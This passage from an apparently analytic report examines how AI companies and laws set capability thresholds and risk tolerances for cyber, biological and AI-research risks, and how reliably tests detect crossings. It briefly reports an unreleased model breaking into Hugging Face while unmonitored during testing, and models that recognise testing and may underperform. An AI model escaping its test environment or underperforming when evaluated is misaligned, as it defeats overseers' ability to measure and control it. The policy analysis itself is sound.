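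A threshold can be derived if the limit covers only the two pathways that use the test result. The added harm then reaches $1 billion at a completion rate of one in 30. This is close to the proposed rule, but the calculation assumes that a model succeeds as often against real companies as in the simulation. Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied estimates for the individual steps, most of them taken from Barrett and colleagues' ransomware model, and got a success rate of 8.4%. Mythos Preview's rate in the simulation was 60%, and they leave this sevenfold difference as an open question.

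They also state that the 32-step threshold would stand even if the harm figures changed. They argue that the first completion marks a real change in ability, and that a yes-or-no test is harder to dispute than a particular success rate. These are good reasons for choosing a warning sign, but they do not connect the threshold to a limit on harm. By contrast, if a large release of radioactive material turned out to be ten times deadlier than the NRC assumed, the NRC's limit on releases would no longer meet its safety goal.

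Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to inform capability thresholds, not to determine them, and Anterola and colleagues say they are following that advice. Even so, an estimate that informs a threshold should be able to change it.

The rule could still be useful as a shared trigger for safeguards. OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold and restricted Mythos Preview anyway. Under a common rule, both companies would have had to act, and outsiders could have repeated the test.

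Two models passed the first level in April 2026, so it does little to distinguish today's leading models. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for finding real software flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended networks. They believe models have already reached the first of these for open-source software.

### A closer link between ability and damage

Halstead and Righetti come closer to deriving a threshold because they name an ability and estimate the damage it would lead to. They study worms that spread between computers by themselves and destroy or lock data. The main obstacle to making one is finding an exceptionally powerful exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

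Between 17 and 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters answered each round of the survey. They had to imagine a study in which a frontier model enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit with three months of full-time work, and to assume that anyone could download the model without safeguards.

The median expert's probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 rose from about 12% to 41%, and the median superforecaster's rose from 5% to 15%. Expected damage from all worms rose from $15 billion to $67 billion for experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion for superforecasters.

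Halstead and Righetti trust a separate risk model more than the survey. The model covers only the first major worm of the year and puts the increase at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. They find the survey's starting figures implausible because the two major worms between 2009 and 2025 imply average damage of only about $1 billion a year.

On any of these central estimates, a company would exceed a limit of $500 million a year and stay within a limit of $100 billion. It would meet a limit of $20 billion according to the risk model but not according to the survey.

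The survey covers only one level of ability, so it can't show where the damage would cross a limit. Suppose damage rose in proportion to the share of hackers who succeed, and a 25% share added $5 billion a year. A limit of $1 billion a year would then put the threshold at 5%. The true relationship may be very different, since a single skilled hacker could release a worm that spreads worldwide. Analysts would need estimates at several levels of ability, and a panel of about 20 people may be too small to give stable ones.

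An advantage of this approach is that researchers could test the ability directly, by giving some hackers the model and seeing how many succeed. The median expert had expected AI to reach the 25% level in the early 2030s. After Mythos Preview, Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a downloadable model of similar ability, without safeguards, would already reach that level.

The survey also casts some doubt on precise exposure factors. Respondents considered two alternatives to releasing the weights immediately: keeping the model on the developer's servers with safeguards, or giving selected defenders four months of unrestricted use before releasing the weights. The median respondent thought both would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several thought skilled attackers would get around safeguards or steal the weights. Restrictions can also prevent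 defenders from using the model to find and fix flaws, an effect that Anterola and colleagues' factors leave out.

Restrictions may not help for long either. Halstead and Righetti suggest that companies consider only the first 6 to 12 months of harm when they set thresholds for misuse, partly because downloadable models were about six months behind the best ones. Suppose that an equally capable downloadable model appears six months after Mythos Preview. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, if Anthropic had served only vetted customers instead of offering public access from the start, the added harm in the first year would be about a third lower, at $68 billion instead of about $102 billion.

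### Why there is no biological threshold yet

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks, measuring harm in casualties instead of dollars, but find too little evidence to estimate its terms. Researchers can use incident reports to find mistakes in a cyber estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody knows how many people would attempt one in a year, how often they would succeed or how many people would die.

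An attack must succeed at several stages in a row. Language models currently help most with the stages that depend on information, but others depend on materials, equipment or practical skill. If one stage has a 1% chance of success, the whole attack has at most a 1% chance, however good the advice on the other stages. Five independent routes through that stage, each with a 1% chance, would raise the ceiling to 4.9%. Automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design could also make the difficult stages easier.

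The available tests mostly measure the easier parts of the process. Leading models score about 52% on a virology test, compared with about 22% for experts, and they score close to the maximum on questions about planning. Neither result shows whether someone could carry out the later stages. Anterola and colleagues want a test that covers the whole process, that models have not mastered and that several organisations have checked. They found none that meets all three requirements.

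Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole process, but other researchers cannot repeat them. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The ratio was 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below a warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. An earlier controlled exercise by RAND, a research organisation, found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI.

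Anterola and colleagues describe a threshold that isn't workable yet but might become so. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage, and analysts would combine these estimates in a simulation. A model would cross the threshold if, for example, the overall chance of success doubled in at least a tenth of the simulation runs, as long as the improvement came mainly from the difficult stages.

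A doubling would be a sensible warning sign, but it has no fixed relationship to a tolerable level of harm. Doubling a chance of one in a million adds one in a million, while doubling a chance of one in 100 adds one in 100. Analysts would still need the number of attempts and the likely casualties to compare the result with a limit.

Direct forecasts avoid this problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the annual probability of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities. A regulator that allowed an increase of at most half a percentage point could use that set of abilities as a capability threshold. But it would then rely on a forecast that nobody can check against a record of past attacks, the same weakness that led Anterola and colleagues not to give a number.

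### A speed limit for AI research

AI that automates AI research could raise the risk of every kind of misuse, because faster progress could leave defenders less time to prepare. Faster progress could also make new models harder to understand and control. Anterola and colleagues consider it infeasible to model the harm from something unprecedented, so they propose a threshold on the rate of AI progress. A model would cross it if progress were at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

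They chose this rule because they think it fits the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have. OpenAI's policy refers to a fivefold acceleration lasting several months, and Anthropic's to a doubling over a year. Three months at five times the usual speed produces 15 months of progress, and a year at double speed produces 24, so each is a gain of 12 months.

To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They compare a company's newest leading model with its leading model from at least three months earlier. In Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, while Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 when it came out 134 days before. That is a rate of

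(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year.

The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times faster, well short of the threshold of five. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

The result depends on the earlier trend, which in this example comes from just two models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the trend had been 8.7 points a year, Mythos Preview would have been exactly at the threshold. Anterola and colleagues recommend calculating the trend over a fixed period. Otherwise, steady acceleration would keep raising the trend, and perhaps no model would ever break it.

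The rule could also miss a slower but longer acceleration. If Anthropic kept up 2.7 times its earlier speed for a full year, it would gain about 20 months of progress without ever crossing the fivefold threshold. That is more than the 12 months implied by either company's wording. Anterola and colleagues intend the rule only as a minimum, and companies could adopt stricter ones.

A new model's score also lags, because it reflects progress that researchers made before they could use that model. By the time the company crosses the threshold, it may have been progressing even faster for some time. The company could also lower its measured speed by delaying a release, unless auditors knew when the model became available internally. The score can't show whether AI caused the acceleration, since the company might have used more computing power. Anterola and colleagues argue that much faster progress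 would justify extra precautions whatever its cause.

To derive the multiple of five from a limit on harm, analysts would need to know how damage depends on the time people have to adapt. For example, software companies might need six months to prepare for a new generation of attacks. If AI advanced at five times the usual speed, six months of progress would take about five weeks, and attackers would have the new abilities for nearly five months before defenders were ready. A regulator could choose between multiples of two and five by estimating the damage during this gap under each and comparing it with the limit.

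## Working out the risk tolerance implied by company policies and laws

AI companies rarely publish a calculation like the ones above. They publish the capability threshold but not the limit on harm, so readers have to infer how much risk a company accepts from the wording of its policy. Laws on frontier AI raise the same problem.

### How to read a threshold

A reader can start by looking for the harm the company wants to prevent, the person or AI system that would cause it, the baseline for comparison, the probability of harm the company would tolerate, and the action it must take at the threshold.

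OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) specifies four of the five for its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry. The harm is a terrorist attack with a known type of biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The attacker is a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The baseline is what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Once a model gives novices "meaningful" help beyond that baseline, OpenAI must secure it and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

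OpenAI describes the danger as a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It does not give a probability, so the requirement could be read as allowing an extra attack every decade or only one every thousand years.

The threshold still implies a tolerance, because the company accepts the risk from models below it and the risk that remains after safeguards from models above it. Suppose a model just below the threshold would add 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deadly attack, and a model just above it would add 0.6 points without safeguards. If the safeguards prevent 90% of those attacks, the stronger model adds only 0.06 points. The company would release the weaker model without the safeguards, so its implied tolerance is at least 0.5 points, about eight times the risk added by the stronger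 model.

Nobody can work out the risk tolerance implied by OpenAI's policy from the policy alone. Staff must set a target for the effectiveness of each safeguard and assess the remaining risk, but the policy gives no figures for either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, similarly argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance.

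OpenAI's baseline is more helpful because it stays at 2021, so a large total increase can't go unnoticed just because it came from a series of small improvements. However, a separate clause weakens this protection by letting OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition would be easy to meet if the other developer had almost no safeguards, so most of the protection depends on how OpenAI interprets "meaningfully".

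### The same thresholds for a much smaller catastrophe

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the EU. This policy covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are at least 40 times as high for people harmed ("thousands" of deaths or injuries) and at least 200 times as high for financial damage ("hundreds of billions" of dollars).

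The capability thresholds hardly changed. The second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeats the High threshold almost word for word, and the top tiers for both weapons and cyberattacks repeat the older policy's "Critical" thresholds. If OpenAI had derived these thresholds from a limit on harm, a smaller catastrophe should have led to lower thresholds, unless it also accepted a higher probability of catastrophe.

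There may be a reasonable explanation for biology, where the ability to kill 50 people might come with the ability to kill thousands. That explanation is less convincing for cyberattacks, because attacks of the smaller size have already happened (NotPetya cost about $10 billion), but no known attack has come close to the larger size.

Under its newer policy, OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which it does not publish. It also treats a model as over a threshold when tests cannot rule that out. This safety margin allows for mistakes in measuring capability, but not for a threshold that was set too high.

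### Reaching the Critical threshold

If a model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the company must take the much stronger step of halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A model crosses this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the policy before any model reached the threshold.

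Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was still rewriting the policy and that a model called Astra, on which it had paused work, might have reached the threshold. An unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated its abilities. The company then made continuous monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing.

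OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold and described the safeguards it would need. The threshold did stop work, but OpenAI had not defined the Critical standard in advance. It therefore had to decide how much remaining risk to accept when a finished policy was already overdue and every week of delay was expensive.

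Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

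Readers have to infer even more about Google DeepMind's risk tolerance. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company links its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase. It lists safeguards that its response to misuse "may include". It explicitly declines to set criteria for accepting the risk that a model pursues its own goals, because it considers its thresholds for that risk exploratory. It is more specific about model theft, matching each threshold to a RAND security level and explaining why the model needs that much protection.

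### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". It never quantified those levels, but the commitment implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks below them. Version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, removed this language.

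*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, Centre for the Governance of AI) describes the company's two main reasons for changing its policy. First, catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer, so if Anthropic stopped while others continued, it might fall behind less careful companies and lose its ability to do safety research. Second, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

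Anthropic now divides its safeguards into those it will maintain regardless of what its competitors do and those it recommends to the whole industry. For chemical and biological weapons, it commits to keeping at least its existing protections, such as filters and access controls. It now only recommends protection against states that try to steal a model. The closest thing to a risk threshold is also only a recommendation, that developers at certain capability levels should make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

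The company also promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report will cover all publicly deployed models and any internal models that could pose significant additional risk. It will assess total and marginal risk and explain why the company decided to proceed. Anthropic (2026) says the reports quantify risk across its deployed models.

An estimate of risk is more relevant than a capability score, so in one respect Anthropic has moved closer to how nuclear regulators work. But a British nuclear inspector can compare an estimate with a published limit, and Anthropic has not set one. The company could report that the risk is unacceptably high and still deploy the model. Under the old policy, a reader could assume that Anthropic would tolerate no more than the risk left after the required safeguards, but the risk it would tolerate now also depends on what competitors do.

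Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubling of the 2018–2024 rate of progress, has the same problem. The baseline is unusually clear, but the policy doesn't tie the threshold to a particular amount of harm. At the threshold, the policy requires Anthropic to pursue relevant goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", but Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments.

Williams and Freund, who were giving their own views rather than GovAI's, disliked the changes at first but became more positive. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. However, they had already doubted that the company would pause, and an escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. They would rather a company admit its constraints than retain a promise it won't follow. They also value the reports because no other company explains its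 decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

Williams and Freund's main remaining worry is that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Version 3.0 required an outside review of a report only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic had removed a significant amount of text. Anthropic partly addressed this in April with version 3.2, which lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding the reports.

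### Two models in April 2026

Events in April 2026 show that a company's thresholds can be a misleading guide to its caution. GPT-5.5 was the weaker of the two models that had completed the simulated network attack. It triggered OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks, which covers models that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, so OpenAI needed safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it.

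No such threshold applied to the stronger model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic's policy had listed cyber operations as a capability under active assessment, without a formal threshold, but version 3.0 removed all references to them, and the company did not explain why. Williams and Freund suggest it may have come to see cyberattacks as unlikely to be catastrophic. Two months later, it nevertheless restricted Mythos Preview to vetted organisations.

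Someone who had read only the two policies would have expected OpenAI to be stricter. Anthropic's decision shows that it had some limit in mind, but not where the limit was or whether it would apply to the next model. Anthropic could also have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking its policy. A formal threshold at least rules that out, although OpenAI's High category is so broad that Mythos Preview might have faced the same requirements as GPT-5.5.

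### Scores for twelve companies

Companies usually don't state their risk tolerance. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. Two researchers scored the policies and two others checked the results.

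Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a lot by adopting commitments that others had already made.

Meta scored highest on defining risk tolerance, with 22%. OpenAI got 16%, xAI got 13%, and the other nine companies were below 10%. No company combined a severity with a probability, and none documented a process for choosing its tolerance. Most did better at describing the harm, scoring at least 25% on that part, and Meta earned 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent.

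No company committed to a measurable target for its safeguards either, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to bypass them below 1%. Without such a target, even a perfect estimate of the danger from an unprotected model would not show how much risk the company accepts after adding safeguards.

These scores measure what companies wrote, not how much risk they took. A company with strict but secret limits would score badly, and one with a clearly written but reckless limit could score well. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its policy. The finding about probability is less open to dispute because anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's scores do not reflect the introduction of Risk Reports.

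### Death tolls without probabilities

Governments have started to rely on these policies. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Measure 4.1 of the code requires them to explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the main risks, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may add estimates of risk. They must also explain why using the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and allow a safety margin.

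The code thus makes the capability threshold an official test of acceptable risk. Requiring a justification is valuable because companies must then explain the link between capability and harm, which most of their policies leave out. But the code lets each company decide what "acceptable" means, and the justification can be purely qualitative. OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as an attempt to quantify capabilities, yet the published descriptions use phrases such as "substantial capability uplift" and contain no numbers. OpenAI has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may address better.

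California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only certain kinds of event, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

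New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

| Source | Deaths | Economic damage | Tolerable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 policy | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None stated |
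| OpenAI's 2026 legal framework | More than 50 | $1 billion | None stated |
| xAI's policy | More than 100 | Over $1 billion | None stated |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion | None stated |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more, including serious injuries | At least $1 billion | None stated |

The state laws use words such as "material" and "unreasonable" instead of a probability. A court could eventually define them more precisely, but a developer can't use them to calculate a threshold today. If legislators added a single figure, like the yearly limits that British nuclear inspectors use, analysts could work back from it to a threshold, even if the figure for AI were much looser.

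California's enforcement of its law may even discourage companies from stating a numerical risk tolerance themselves. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains, the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own published policy, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Prosecutors would have a specific claim to disprove if a company promised to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000, but not if it promised only "appropriate" safeguards. If the government set the tolerance, companies could not avoid it through vague wording.

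### Perplexity as a limit

The newest proposal would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, rather than set thresholds for particular dangers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the proposal on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

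OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Before each word or part of a word, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. If p is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Developers calculate the score after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

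Perplexity has some practical advantages. Kaplan (2026) agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply of 4 December, that developers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Perplexity should also detect improvements that a compute threshold would miss, such as more efficient training methods. A commenter from the evaluation group METR makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

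The score's biggest problem is that it omits what a model learns later from reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises, show how much this matters. The capability index here is Anthropic's version of the one used to measure the speed of AI progress.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
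|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index, equal to about 16 months of progress at the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year. If companies had agreed not to let the loss fall below 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index.

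A limit could encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks could be more dangerous. Companies could also change the score by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. Each company currently measures the loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the scores, according to oaoage. Companies would need a shared test before they could agree on a common limit.

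Even a perfect measure of general ability would be harder to link to harm than the thresholds for biology or cyberattacks. Those thresholds describe something an attacker could do, so analysts can at least ask who would do it and how much damage would follow. Two models with the same perplexity could differ in how good they are at biology and in whether they obey their developer or deceive it. Perplexity alone also doesn't show how a model's ability compares with people's, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

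The proposal makes more sense if perplexity only determines when companies must stop and check their safeguards. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A monitoring failure is much closer to a loss of control than low perplexity is, so the monitoring test would provide most of the protection. Anthropic's alternative would measure this more directly by tracking how well models can evade monitoring, along with their general capability and their effect on the speed of AI research.

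Constantin points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. To choose the first limit on safety grounds, researchers would need to find out how monitoring gets worse as the loss falls. Kaplan's figures suggest that the answer would depend on the amount of reinforcement learning.

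## Checking that a threshold is measured reliably and tracks real harm

A capability threshold can fail even if a company follows its policy exactly, because testers may not notice that a model has crossed it, or because crossing it may have little effect on how much harm follows. More test runs make a crossing easier to notice. Whether a crossing affects harm depends on people, laboratories and defences, which researchers have only recently begun to study in large trials.

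### What ten attempts can show

The cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose depends on how often a model finishes a simulated attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts, which suggests a success rate of 20%, but much lower or higher rates could give the same result. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact 95% confidence interval, runs from about 3% to 56%. It excludes rates so low that two or more successes would have less than a 2.5% chance, and rates so high that two or fewer would have less than a 2.5% chance.

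Claude Opus 4.6 never finished in ten attempts. The highest rate compatible with that result is the solution of

(1 − p)^10 = 0.025,

which is about 31%. (The calculation for clean safety records used 0.05 because it needed only an upper limit. A two-sided interval splits the 5% between its ends.) Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are on opposite sides of the proposed threshold, yet both results would be unsurprising if each model's true rate were 10%.

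Results for a single model can also vary a lot between evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, first reported that Mythos Preview had finished three times in ten, then six times in ten in a later evaluation. Chance alone could explain the difference.

Anterola and colleagues didn't want one lucky run to trigger their threshold, so their rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. This gives no protection. If a model finishes once in n attempts, the lower end is

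1 − 0.975^(1/n),

which is above zero however large n is. It is 0.25% for one success in ten and 0.0025% for one in a thousand. A model with a true rate of zero can never succeed, so any success rules out zero, and the rule fires.

Whether the rule catches a model therefore depends on chance in many cases. In ten attempts, it would catch a model with a true rate of 1% about 10% of the time, one with a rate of 5% about 40% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% about 89% of the time.

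Requiring the lower end of the interval to be above 5% would guard against a lucky run, since a model would need three successes in ten to reach the threshold. But GPT-5.5 would then fall below the threshold, and so would a model with a true success rate of 20% about two-thirds of the time. The upper end of the interval is more useful for a safety rule. The developer would add safeguards unless the upper end was below a tolerable rate.

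In the part of Anterola and colleagues' cyber estimate that uses this simulation, added harm reaches $1 billion a year at a completion rate of one in 30. To rule out that rate, testers would need to see 109 failures in a row, which would take about 11 billion tokens at 100 million tokens per attempt.

### Budgets, test software and worn-out benchmarks

A confidence interval accounts only for random error, so it cannot correct for a test that systematically makes a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

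The computing budget is one source of such errors. Models did up to 59% better in the simulation when their budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of the gains levelling off. A model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens might therefore finish the simulation with a billion. Anterola and colleagues sensibly fix the budget so that anyone can repeat the test and compare companies, but an attacker can use more tokens and retry after failing. Ten attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, give a 40% chance of at least one success, unless earlier failures alert the defenders.

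The choice of tasks and the software that connects the model to its tools can matter even more. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, the best success rate was about 20%, but GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of the tasks with OpenAI's own test software. If a policy set a threshold at 50% without specifying the version of the test, a company could fall on either side of it.

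Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and may perform worse as a result. Anterola and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to help people slightly less than its predecessor in Anthropic's biology trials. Repeating a test affected in this way would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading result.

Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Leading models score about 93% on Cybench, the set of hacking problems that Murray and colleagues used in their risk models, so the benchmark can no longer tell these systems apart. METR (2026) explains that companies used to be able to rule out some biological risks because their models did worse than experts on biology tests. By early 2025, however, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score is much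 weaker evidence that a model can give much help in a laboratory than a low score was that it could not.

Developers can write harder or more realistic tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because the tidy charts in earlier tests may miss the ambiguity of real results. Developers can also combine several kinds of evidence, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends on behalf of the leading developers in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). But the forum acknowledges that which combination would be enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold is still unclear.

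### Adding safeguards in case of a crossing

A developer that can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold can apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when its tests could not rule out that the model had reached the company's lower biological threshold. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 that August, treating the model as having met its High threshold for biology although the company said it did not have "definitive evidence" of this.

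This precautionary approach puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer. If the tests are poor, the company has to run a more restricted product, and biologists with legitimate questions get more refusals. The approach works only if the safeguards are ready in time. METR suspects that the filters companies now use to block dangerous biology questions took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company needs to start developing safeguards before its tests show an urgent need.

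Precaution helps much less when the wording of the threshold is unclear. In its April 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower threshold, which concerns known types of weapon. The upper threshold concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic wrote that on a literal reading, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" give significant help to people working on such weapons. It concluded that this reading did not match the risks its policy was meant to address and that Opus 4.7 was below the threshold. It added that it would probably revise the wording.

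Anthropic may well be right about the risks, since a line that many existing models have crossed does little to identify the dangerous ones. But it added safeguards when it had doubts about the lower threshold and not when it had doubts about the wording of the upper one. A company that interprets a threshold after seeing the test results can choose a reading that keeps its model below the line. Better measurement can't prevent this. The company would have to specify in advance which results count as a crossing, and Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic's current policy leaves that to be decided in each system card.

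### How much risk a missed crossing adds

Any chance of missing a crossing adds to the very risk that the threshold is meant to limit. Take the invented model from the discussion of company policies, which adds 0.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deadly attack without safeguards and 0.06 points with them. If testers miss the crossing with probability m, the average added risk is

(1 − m) × 0.06 + m × 0.6.

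Suppose a model that has crossed the threshold passes a test 20% of the time, and the company adds safeguards if the model passes at least once in ten attempts. The chance of missing the crossing is 0.8^10, or 11%, and the average added risk is 0.12 points, twice what it would be if the company always added the safeguards. If a poor test set-up lowered the pass rate to 5%, the company would miss the crossing 60% of the time and the average added risk would rise to 0.38 points.

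Better safeguards can't make up for a missed crossing, because the company won't be using them. In the 20% case, improving them from 90% to 99% effective lowers the average added risk from 0.12 to 0.07 points. Doubling the number of test attempts to 20, with the original safeguards, lowers it slightly more, to 0.066 points. Ten more test attempts would probably be much cheaper than safeguards that let through a tenth as many attacks.

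### A trial with 153 novices

Even a perfectly measured score is a weak indicator of danger if people can't use the model's help at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

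Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Together these resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

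Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate. The interval includes 2, the level of uplift that Anthropic treats as a warning sign in its own trials.

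The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and those who succeeded did so about six days sooner. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison. Still, it is some evidence against a very large effect from the models of the time.

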